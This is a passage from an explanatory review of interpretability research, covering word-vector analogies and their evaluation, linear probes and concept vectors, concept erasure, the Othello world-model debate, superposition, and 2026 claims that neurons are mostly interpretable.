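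The analogy can fail without the logarithm. The entries then equal 1 + 0.2*ss*′ + 0.5*tt*′ + 0.1(*st*)(*s*′*t*′), and the last term adds a third coordinate of 0.32*st*. This is 0.32 for "man" and "queen" and −0.32 for "woman" and "king", so "king" − "man" + "woman" has a third coordinate of −0.95, instead of the 0.32 of "queen". The result is closer to "king" (1.10 away) than to "queen" (1.26 away). Dropping the third dimension, which is the weakest, repairs the analogy. In Karkada and colleagues' version of the table, which approximates the logarithm, the coefficient of the last term is only 0.008. Korchinski and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia, vectors from the logarithmic table solved more analogies than vectors from the raw ratios.

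Logarithms also explain why adding two word vectors can give a meaningful result. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues found that the sum of the vectors for "Vietnam" and "capital" is close to the vector for "Hanoi". Adding two words' vectors roughly multiplies the probabilities of the words that appear near them, so the sum tends to be close to words that fit both contexts.

The model also explains why analogies still work after one deletes the co-occurrences of the pairs that illustrate them, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". The gender direction comes mainly from how "king" and "queen" each co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 table entries, but each word has only one partner that differs from it only in sex, so deleting those entries changes 0.4% of the table. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed on Wikipedia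 that such deletions barely reduce accuracy.

An earlier explanation, *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), treated text as a random walk through a space of meanings in which no direction is special. Korchinski and colleagues object that this would make all the patterns in the PMI table equally strong, whereas their strengths vary widely in real text. Their own model is also simplified, since it leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that apply only to some words, such as "has petals", which applies only to plants.

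### Problems with the analogy test

The 2013 experiments on the Google test did not allow any of the three words in the question as the answer. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction. Without it, for questions of the form "man is to woman as king is to what?", the nearest word was the one in the position of "king" in 93% of cases and the one in the position of "woman" in 5%.

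The rule is reasonable for solving puzzles, since people wouldn't answer "king" either, but it makes the score a poor measure of whether the steps match. If "queen" happens to be the closest other word to "king", a small step in almost any direction gives the right answer. Linzen tested this with a baseline that ignores "man" and "woman" and picks the closest other word to "king". On plurals, it got 70% right. Subtracting the singular-to-plural step instead of adding it still got 45% right.

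The baseline does poorly on superlatives such as "worst", so the step itself matters there. Accuracy ranged from 13% to 90% across categories. Common capitals and comparatives such as "worse" did well, while currencies and adverbs such as "amazingly" did badly. Some relations also worked much better in one direction. Going from a city to its US state succeeded in 69% of cases, but going from a state to a city did so in only 17%. Many cities share a state, so the steps from Sacramento and Chicago to their states can't be expected to match exactly. Even for common capitals, accuracy fell from 90% to 53% when Linzen reversed the questions.

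A higher total score can also come with weaker evidence for directions. Vectors trained on two neighbours either side of each word scored 53%, compared with 60% for vectors trained on five. The closest-word baseline scored about 11% with the first set and 24% with the second, so the step added about 42 percentage points in the first set and about 36 in the second.

Anna Rogers, Aleksandr Drozd and Bofang Li made a similar criticism in 2017, showing that the method depends on the words already having similar vectors. Results also depend on which relations are tested. In 2016, Anna Gladkova and colleagues built BATS, a test that covers 40 relations evenly, including word formation and dictionary relations such as synonymy. GloVe scored below 30% on BATS, compared with about 75% on the original kind of test, as Lee and colleagues recount. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen,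 Peterson and Griffiths (2017) likewise found that parallelograms match human judgments much better for some relations than for others. They also argued that the geometry is too restrictive. For example, distances in a vector space are the same in both directions, while people's judgments of similarity can depend on the order.

### How much the steps have in common

The analogy can succeed even when the step from "man" to "woman" differs considerably from the step from "king" to "queen". If both steps have length *L* and the cosine similarity between them is *c*, adding the first step to "king" gives a point whose squared distance is *L*² from "king" and 2*L*²(1 − *c*) from "queen". "Queen" is therefore closer than "king" only if *c* is above 0.5. At 0.3, "queen" is 1.18 step lengths away and "king" is 1, but "queen" can still be the nearest remaining word once the rule excludes "king".

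Linzen ranked words by cosine similarity instead of distance, so this threshold applies only roughly to those results. Still, the endpoint was nearest to the starting word 93% of the time, which suggests that most steps were far from identical.

These steps can still share a direction. Karkada and colleagues compared the steps within each category, such as all those from one verb form to another, and found that they looked like a shared vector plus random noise. If the shared part has length 1, and each pair's noise has a squared length of 2 and is at right angles to the shared part and to the other pairs' noise, then two steps have a cosine similarity of only 1/3, and each step has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the shared direction. Averaging ten steps reduces the squared length of the noise to 0.2 and raises the similarity with the shared direction to 0.91. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues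 had found that averaging ten example pairs improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, as one would expect if the pairs share a direction.

Accuracy is an unreliable measure of the strength of this shared part. As Karkada and colleagues added dimensions, the shared part first grew relative to the noise, but then the noise began to dominate. "Japan" + "Paris" − "France" moved further from "Tokyo", but "Tokyo" could still be the nearest word because the other words had spread out too.

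A correct analogy is therefore weak evidence that one pair's step can be reused for another. The evidence is stronger when an average step works on new pairs and clearly beats a baseline that ignores the step. Even then, it only suggests that pairs with that relation partly share a direction, while a substantial part of each step depends on the particular words. Because the word vectors are fixed, it also doesn't show that the direction stays the same in different sentences.

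### Vector arithmetic in transformers

A transformer's activations depend on the whole context, and the model might not use them for word arithmetic. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2024), Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick looked for such arithmetic in language models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They gave the models an example pair, such as Poland and Warsaw, followed by a new country. In a key step, a feedforward network added a vector that moved the activation from the country towards its capital. They found similar additions for capitalising words and forming the past tense.

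This is better evidence of reuse than an analogy score, because the addition is part of how the model produces its answer. But the models used this mechanism only for facts and word forms they had to recall from training, not when the answer was already in the prompt.

Later results suggest that some of the same statistics shape both word vectors and transformers. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorisation argument to a simplified next-token predictor, whose output scores fit a table of which words follow which contexts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses word-pair counts to predict how related words are arranged, including the months in a circle. It reports matching arrangements in both word embeddings and large language models.

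Some of the relations that have consistent directions in word vectors also have them in language models. Lee and colleagues' survey lists directions in the final layer of Llama 2 7B for gender, plurals, verb forms, translation and capitals, but reports that researchers did not find one for the relation between a part and its whole. Common relations, such as country to capital, are more often linear than rare ones, such as company to chief executive.

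## Probes and concept vectors in deep networks, from 2016

Training a small classifier, called a probe, on labelled activations is a more flexible way to look for concept directions than using word analogies. Analogies need matched pairs such as "king" and "queen", and photographs rarely come in such pairs. A deep network also has a different activation at every layer, so a concept might have a direction in one layer but not in another.

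### Training and reading a linear probe

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) run labelled inputs through a trained network and record the activation *h* at one layer. A probe then computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* has a row of weights and *b* a constant for each class. Training the probe adjusts only *W* and *b*, not the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers.

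A probe for a yes-or-no concept needs only one row of weights. Suppose a probe for lions has weights (1.5, −1) and constant −0.5, and a photo of a lion has the activation (2, 1). The score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) gives a probability of 0.82. The right answer is 1, so the error is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, and training adds a small multiple of 0.18 × (2, 1) to the weights. If the photo had shown no lion, training would have subtracted a small multiple of 0.82 × (2, 1). Over many photos, the weights become a sum of lion activations minus a sum of other activations, with the photos the probe gets most wrong counting most. The weights are a direction in the readout sense, because a new photo's score depends only on its activation's projection onto them.

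Alain and Bengio put probes at 17 points in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw pixels to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Later layers make the information about the photo easier for a linear classifier to use. They can't add to that information, because each layer computes its output from the previous layer's.

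Probes also need a baseline. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with weights that were still random, the probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. A low error therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything about the concept, unless the same probe does clearly worse on an untrained copy.

### Concept activation vectors

A probe can find stripes in a layer even if the network doesn't use them to recognise zebras. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to measure whether the "zebra" output is sensitive to stripes.

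The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activations at one layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the *concept activation vector*. For each zebra photo, the user computes the gradient of the "zebra" logit, a list of how fast the logit rises as each entry of the activation increases. The dot product of the gradient and the concept vector is the photo's sensitivity to stripes. With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a step of 0.1 towards "striped" raises the logit by about 0.014. The final score is the fraction of zebra photos with a positive sensitivity.

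Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. "Striped" passed for zebras, as did "red" for fire engines and "female" for aprons, although none of these concepts was among the network's class labels.

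Kim and colleagues also checked the concept scores against a direct test. They trained four networks on photos with captions printed on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on photos without captions, where a network that relied on captions would fail. The concept scores closely matched the test results. When 50 people used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right only 52% of the time.

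The score depends only on the sign of each effect, so a tiny effect that is always positive scores 1. The concept vector also reflects whatever else the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, probably because the CEO pictures showed suits and ties.

### Single units and combinations

A concept direction could also lie along the axis of a single unit. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested how often this happens in image classifiers. A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same calculation at every position in the image, so its output is a map. They marked the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with labelled regions for 1,197 concepts, from colours to kinds of scene. They divided the area of overlap by the total area covered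 by the two regions together, and counted the unit as a detector if this score was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels that share only 8 pixels score 8/192, or 0.042.

Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as single units. To check this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, another image classifier. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotated activations contain the same information. So training had aligned some concepts with individual units. AlexNet applies ReLU to each unit separately, which makes the unit axes different from other directions. There is no similar reason to expect alignment in a transformer's residual stream. A linear probe's accuracy would not reveal the alignment, because it stays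 the same when the probe's weights are rotated along with the activations.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used the same pictures but learned a weight for every unit in the layer. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted combination outlined the concept in a picture at least as well as the best single unit for 76% of concepts, and detected whether the concept was present at least as well for 88%. Most of the exceptions in detection had 20 or fewer training pictures. Detection accuracy levelled off at about 15 units for scenes and by about 50 for most other categories. Units also contributed to several concepts each, including one that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

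The two results are compatible. Single units match concepts far better than random directions do, but even the best unit usually captures a concept only partially. Fong and Vedaldi also tried arithmetic on their concept vectors and found that "grass" + "blue" − "green" was closest to "sky". The cosine similarity was only 0.17, so this is weak evidence for a reusable colour direction.

Language models show a similar mixture. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited probes to a small number of neurons in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, detecting phrases such as "social security" required combinations of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. In middle layers, some single neurons seemed dedicated to broad properties of the text, such as whether it was Python code.

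### Memorising and confounding

A sufficiently powerful probe can itself learn a task from any activation that identifies the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much probes do this when reading parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. The control task gives each word a random tag and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tag 17. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

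| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger one could have done nearly as well with meaningless tags. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may be because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

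*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. The control task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe then scores badly if it needs a complicated rule or many examples, even if its final accuracy is high.

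Neither measure detects a *confounded* concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If its negative examples are the names of other people, the probe may respond to anything political, including "The Democratic Party". If the negative examples are random words, it may respond to any person, since few random words name people. A probe that responds to all people could be highly selective without being a politician probe. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that the activations encode the target property, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to.

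### Erasing a concept

If one direction carries a concept, removing that direction should make the concept unreadable. *Null It Out* (2020) applied this idea in a procedure called iterative nullspace projection. The procedure trains a linear classifier, subtracts each activation's projection onto the classifier's weights, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until the classifiers do no better than chance. The number of rounds seems to equal the number of dimensions that carry the concept.

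That count can be too high. In the earlier toy example, after "queen" has moved, "man" is at (1, 1), "king" at (4, 1), "woman" at (1, 3) and "queen" at (7, 3). The classifier that separates the male and female words by the widest gap uses the direction (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves the first coordinate, which averages 2.5 for the male words and 4 for the female ones. The next classifier can use this difference, and a second round would remove the remaining coordinate too. But the two groups' averages differ by (1.5, 2), which is (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. Removing that direction instead makes the averages equal in one round.

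*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found the same with real word vectors. A single projection along the difference between averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the older method and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

*LEACE* (2023) works out the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier for a concept from achieving a lower average training loss than a constant guess. For a yes-or-no concept, it rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, removes the direction along which the average activations with and without the concept differ, and undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this never takes more than one direction. That is true however the network stores the concept, so the number of directions erased is weak evidence of how many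 carry it.

What remains after the erasure is more informative, as the two ways of storing 1,024 drawings show. If each attribute has its own direction, erasing size makes the large and small versions of every drawing identical, so no classifier can distinguish them. If each drawing has its own axis, erasing one direction also makes the averages of the large and small drawings equal, but a linear classifier can still get 1,022 of the 1,024 right. It does this by giving one large and one small drawing extreme scores on the wrong side, which balances the averages. The usual training loss penalises those two errors so heavily that the classifier appears useless. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also warns that a linear score can still rank most examples correctly when the averages are equal.

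### The Othello board

The best-known dispute over how to interpret a probe's results concerns a model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of squares. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The error was still only 0.02% when they removed all games with one of the four possible openings from the training data, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

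They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but nonlinearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the probe labels from black, white and empty to "mine", "yours" and empty, where "mine" means the colour of the current player. In their tests, linear probes reached 62% to 75% accuracy with the original labels, depending on the layer. With the new labels, they reached 91% at the input and over 99% in later layers.

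The first set of labels fails because the current player changes with every move, as Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it doesn't, and let *t* be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign:

| | black's turn (*t* = +1) | white's turn (*t* = −1) |
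|---|---|---|
| mine (*m* = +1) | black | white |
| yours (*m* = −1) | white | black |

If the activation contains *m* and *t* as two coordinates, the black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white discs are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two colours. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would have nothing to erase. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the data. Getting those right and guessing the colour of the rest would score about 76%, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues found. A probe with a hidden layer can combine *m* and *t* itself, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probes did so, in which case the nonlinearity was in the probe.

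Whether a representation counts as linear depends on how the concept is defined, so researchers could arguably make any code linear by redefining the concept to fit. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem with the example of a model of gravity that stores the square of a distance, which could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. In Othello, there are independent reasons to label pieces "mine" and "yours" rather than by colour. Swapping all the colours turns black's legal moves into white's, so a network that uses these labels can apply one set of rules to both players. Nanda also reports that Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation before the result was known, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a nonlinear one. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations made the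 model choose moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

Such edits are necessary because a network may hold information that it doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board in a one-layer Othello model, but editing it did not change the model's moves to match. Editing the board did change the moves in a four-layer model. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the original eight-layer model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, so even that model doesn't always depend on the complete board.

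### Probes in recent language models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello result to seven standard language-model designs, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, by training each on the game. They reported up to 99% accuracy at linking the models' representations to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned similar board features.

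On ordinary text, probes often work best on a layer before the last. Lee and colleagues' survey reports that probes for sentiment work best in the middle layers, and that probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through the network. In ResNet-50, probe accuracy rose all the way to the last layer, but those probes predicted the same labels that the network was trained to output.

Researchers now also design control tasks for particular confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from written-out reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which of these activations lead to a correct answer when copied into a run where the model answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore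 shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 by chance. All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 in LLaMA and 0.26 in Qwen, so they detected more than position.

A control like this rules out one confound within one dataset, but it doesn't show that the probe will work on different data. Othello provides an extreme example of this kind of failure. Nanda trained a linear probe for black and white on odd-numbered moves only, where it was almost perfect. On even-numbered moves, it would have got most discs wrong, but it worked reasonably well once Nanda reversed its answers. No test on odd-numbered moves could have revealed this.

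Erasure has the same weakness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes removing a concept across a whole dataset from removing it within each category of the task. In the simplified picture of Othello above, black and white discs have equal averages over all moves, but a linear probe separates them almost perfectly when the data contain only one player's turns. Similarly, in language models, a probe for truth trained on one kind of statement may fail on another, or even give reversed predictions.

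## Storing more concepts than there are dimensions, from 2022

Researchers usually train a probe for one concept at a time, but a single activation has to represent many concepts at once. Early studies of individual neurons suggested that networks do not give each concept its own neuron. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's image classifier from 2014, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, and popular accounts such as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used it to introduce the subject.

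Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. In January 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues still assumed in *NeuronScope* that polysemantic neurons are widespread.

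A neuron can respond to unrelated things just because the network's directions don't line up with its neurons. If "cat" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "car" is at (0.6, −0.8), both excite the first neuron, although the two directions are at right angles and so don't interfere. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. In a layer of neurons, it forces some neurons to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature, but polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition.

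### A network small enough to check

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training ever produces superposition, using a network whose features they chose themselves. The input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to reconstruct it:

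*h* = *Wx*, and *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Multiplying by *W*ᵀ takes the dot product of *h* with each of these directions, so the network reads every feature along the same direction it used to store it. It then adds a constant from the list *b* to each result and applies ReLU. The loss is the sum of *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² over all features, where *I*ᵢ is the importance assigned to feature *i*.

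In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features to store in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the network stored the five most important and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, and the less important features were the first to share dimensions. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five at every level of sparsity, much as PCA would.

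The smallest case shows why both sparsity and the ReLU matter. Suppose two features, each either on or off, share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. The network reads the first as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). If only the first is on, *h* is 1 and the readings are correctly 1 and 0. If only the second is on, *h* is −1 and the readings are correctly 0 and 1. If both are on, they cancel and both readings are incorrectly 0.

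If the features are equally important and each is on with probability *p*, independently of the other, this arrangement has an average loss of 2*p*². Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always guessing *p* for the other has an average loss of *p*(1 − *p*), so sharing is better when *p* is below 1/3. At *p* = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 otherwise. Without the ReLU, turning on the first feature would produce a reading of −1 for the second, and no way of sharing the dimension would beat giving it to one feature.

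### Five features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were sparse enough, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of −0.81.

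Suppose the features are A, B, C, D and E, in order around the pentagon, and only A is on, at full strength. If the vectors have length 1, the dot products are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU sets the negative ones to 0. Adding a constant of −0.31 before the ReLU would also remove the values for B and E, but it would reduce A to 0.69. Making each vector 1.20 long and using a constant of −0.45 gives 1 for A and 0 for the others. However, a feature with a strength below about 0.31 then disappears.

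The errors are worse when two features are on at once. If A and C are both on, the network outputs 0 for each of them and 0.45 for B, which is off. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example, in which a network confuses "dog" and "heart" together with "apple". If A and B are both on, the network identifies the right features but outputs 1.45 for each. When each feature is on 5% of the time, two or more are on together in only 2.3% of inputs. When each is on half the time, this happens in 81% of inputs, which is too often for the pentagon to be useful.

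The pentagon also produces polysemantic neurons. If the two dimensions are neurons and A lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron responds most strongly to A and more weakly to B and E, so the inputs that activate it contain three unrelated concepts.

### Interference in a large space

A language model's embedding space has far more dimensions than a plane. Two random directions in a space with *d* dimensions have a cosine similarity that averages zero and typically has a magnitude of about 1/√*d*. In 1,000 dimensions that is about 0.03, so a single active feature barely changes the measured value of another.

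The disturbances add up, though. Suppose 50 other features are active at strength 1, in random directions. Each shifts the reading up or down by about 0.032. Many of these shifts cancel, so the total is typically √50 × 0.032, or about 0.22, instead of 50 × 0.032 = 1.6. A feature then reads as 1 ± 0.22 if it is present and 0 ± 0.22 if it is absent.

This is good enough for a probe of one concept. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would wrongly detect the concept in about 1.3% of the inputs that lack it. But if the network stores 100,000 features and a later layer has to detect which are active, the same error rate produces about 1,300 false detections alongside the 50 real ones. With only five active features, the noise falls to 0.07 and such errors almost never occur. The number of features active at once therefore matters much more than the number stored, and a probe's high accuracy on one concept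 doesn't mean all the others are readable.

### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into bounds on the number of dimensions a layer needs to store *m* features and read each one accurately, whatever combination of up to *k* features is active. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: that the activation is a sum of one vector per feature (linear storage), and that a single dot product recovers each feature's strength to within a fixed error ε (linear reading).

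One solution is to choose vectors with pairwise cosine similarities below ε/*k*. Even if the errors from all the active features have the same sign, the total error stays within *k* × ε/*k* = ε. Among *m* random vectors, the largest cosine similarity is roughly proportional to √(log *m*/*d*), so getting it below ε/*k* requires a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m*. Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement can do much better.

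If features don't have to be read linearly, far fewer dimensions are enough. Classical results on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, use an algorithm that searches for the list of feature strengths with the smallest total among all those that would produce the observed activation. The table compares how the requirements grow when the number of active features rises from 10 to 50, with a million features stored.

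| How the features are read | Dimensions grow in proportion to | Growth from 10 to 50 active features |
|---|---|---|
| linearly, enough to guarantee success | *k*² log *m* | 25-fold |
| linearly, minimum for any arrangement | (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) | 13-fold |
| by a non-linear search | *k* log(*m*/*k*) | 4-fold |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to predict how many neurons a particular model needs. But they show that the number of neurons needed grows slowly with the number of features stored. Going from a million features to a trillion only doubles log *m*, so the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. The number of neurons needed grows much faster with the number of features active at once, especially with linear reading.

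Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a constant and applying a nonlinear function, as a neuron in the next layer does, barely raises the limit. One layer of neurons therefore can't come close to what the non-linear search achieves. However, the linear bounds are for guaranteed accuracy on every combination, including the most unlucky ones. A network that tolerates occasional errors can use fewer dimensions, because typical noise grows with the square root of *k*.

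Features can also be stored along quite similar directions without their readings interfering, as long as the vector used to read each feature is nearly at right angles to the vectors that *other* features add. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Reading "cat" by taking the dot product with (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Reading "happy" with (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy".

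These bounds concern storing and reading features, but a network also has to compute with them. *what are polysemantic neurons* makes this point about the exponential estimates, which may overstate how many features a working network can use.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

The toy model and the theorems show that superposition is possible and can save space, but not that it explains the cat-and-car neuron. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition doesn't explain that neuron, and that the 2020 study had misread its evidence. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

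On the new reading, the neuron detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or a car seen from an angle. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. These cases are the best evidence for the new reading, because a neuron that only combined cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a pool table. Cammarata clarified in a revision on 30 October that the neuron does still respond to cats and cars.

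The 2020 study also showed a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog neurons in the next layer. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stores "car" in a combination of neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata now reports that no later layer uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right form for superposition.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture that kept the deep layers from learning well. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, not neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had a single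 neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had a neuron for each kind.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks pack in unrelated concepts as soon as they run short of neurons. But it doesn't contradict the toy model's mathematics, because the features in the basic toy model are independent of each other, so the network has no related features to merge. In photographs, different cars have a great deal in common, so a network loses little information by using one neuron for all of them.

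Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemantic neurons by *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron that has learned one pattern starts responding to a related one, then to something related to that. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call its inputs unrelated, although each step made sense. Under superposition, concepts would instead share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so the combinations would be close to arbitrary.

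### How clean are language models?

For language models, Cammarata counts *poles*, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output, instead of whole neurons. In many current models, the output can be strong in either direction, and the two poles can have different roles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main role, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

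Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figures, because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The tools also mistake some related activations for unrelated ones. The *Titanic* neuron sometimes activated just before the word "boat", and the tool missed the connection because it looked only at the preceding text.

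Newer models account for only part of the improvement over 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had just one main meaning. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 1.7% from 2023, which counted only neurons whose explanations captured most of the variation in their activity. A neuron can have one recognisable main meaning without meeting that standard.

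Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK. Another objection is that even if every label were right, understanding each neuron separately would not reveal what a combination of neurons does. Nanda gave the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

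Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of neurons, called experts, and passes each token through only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. So the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe.

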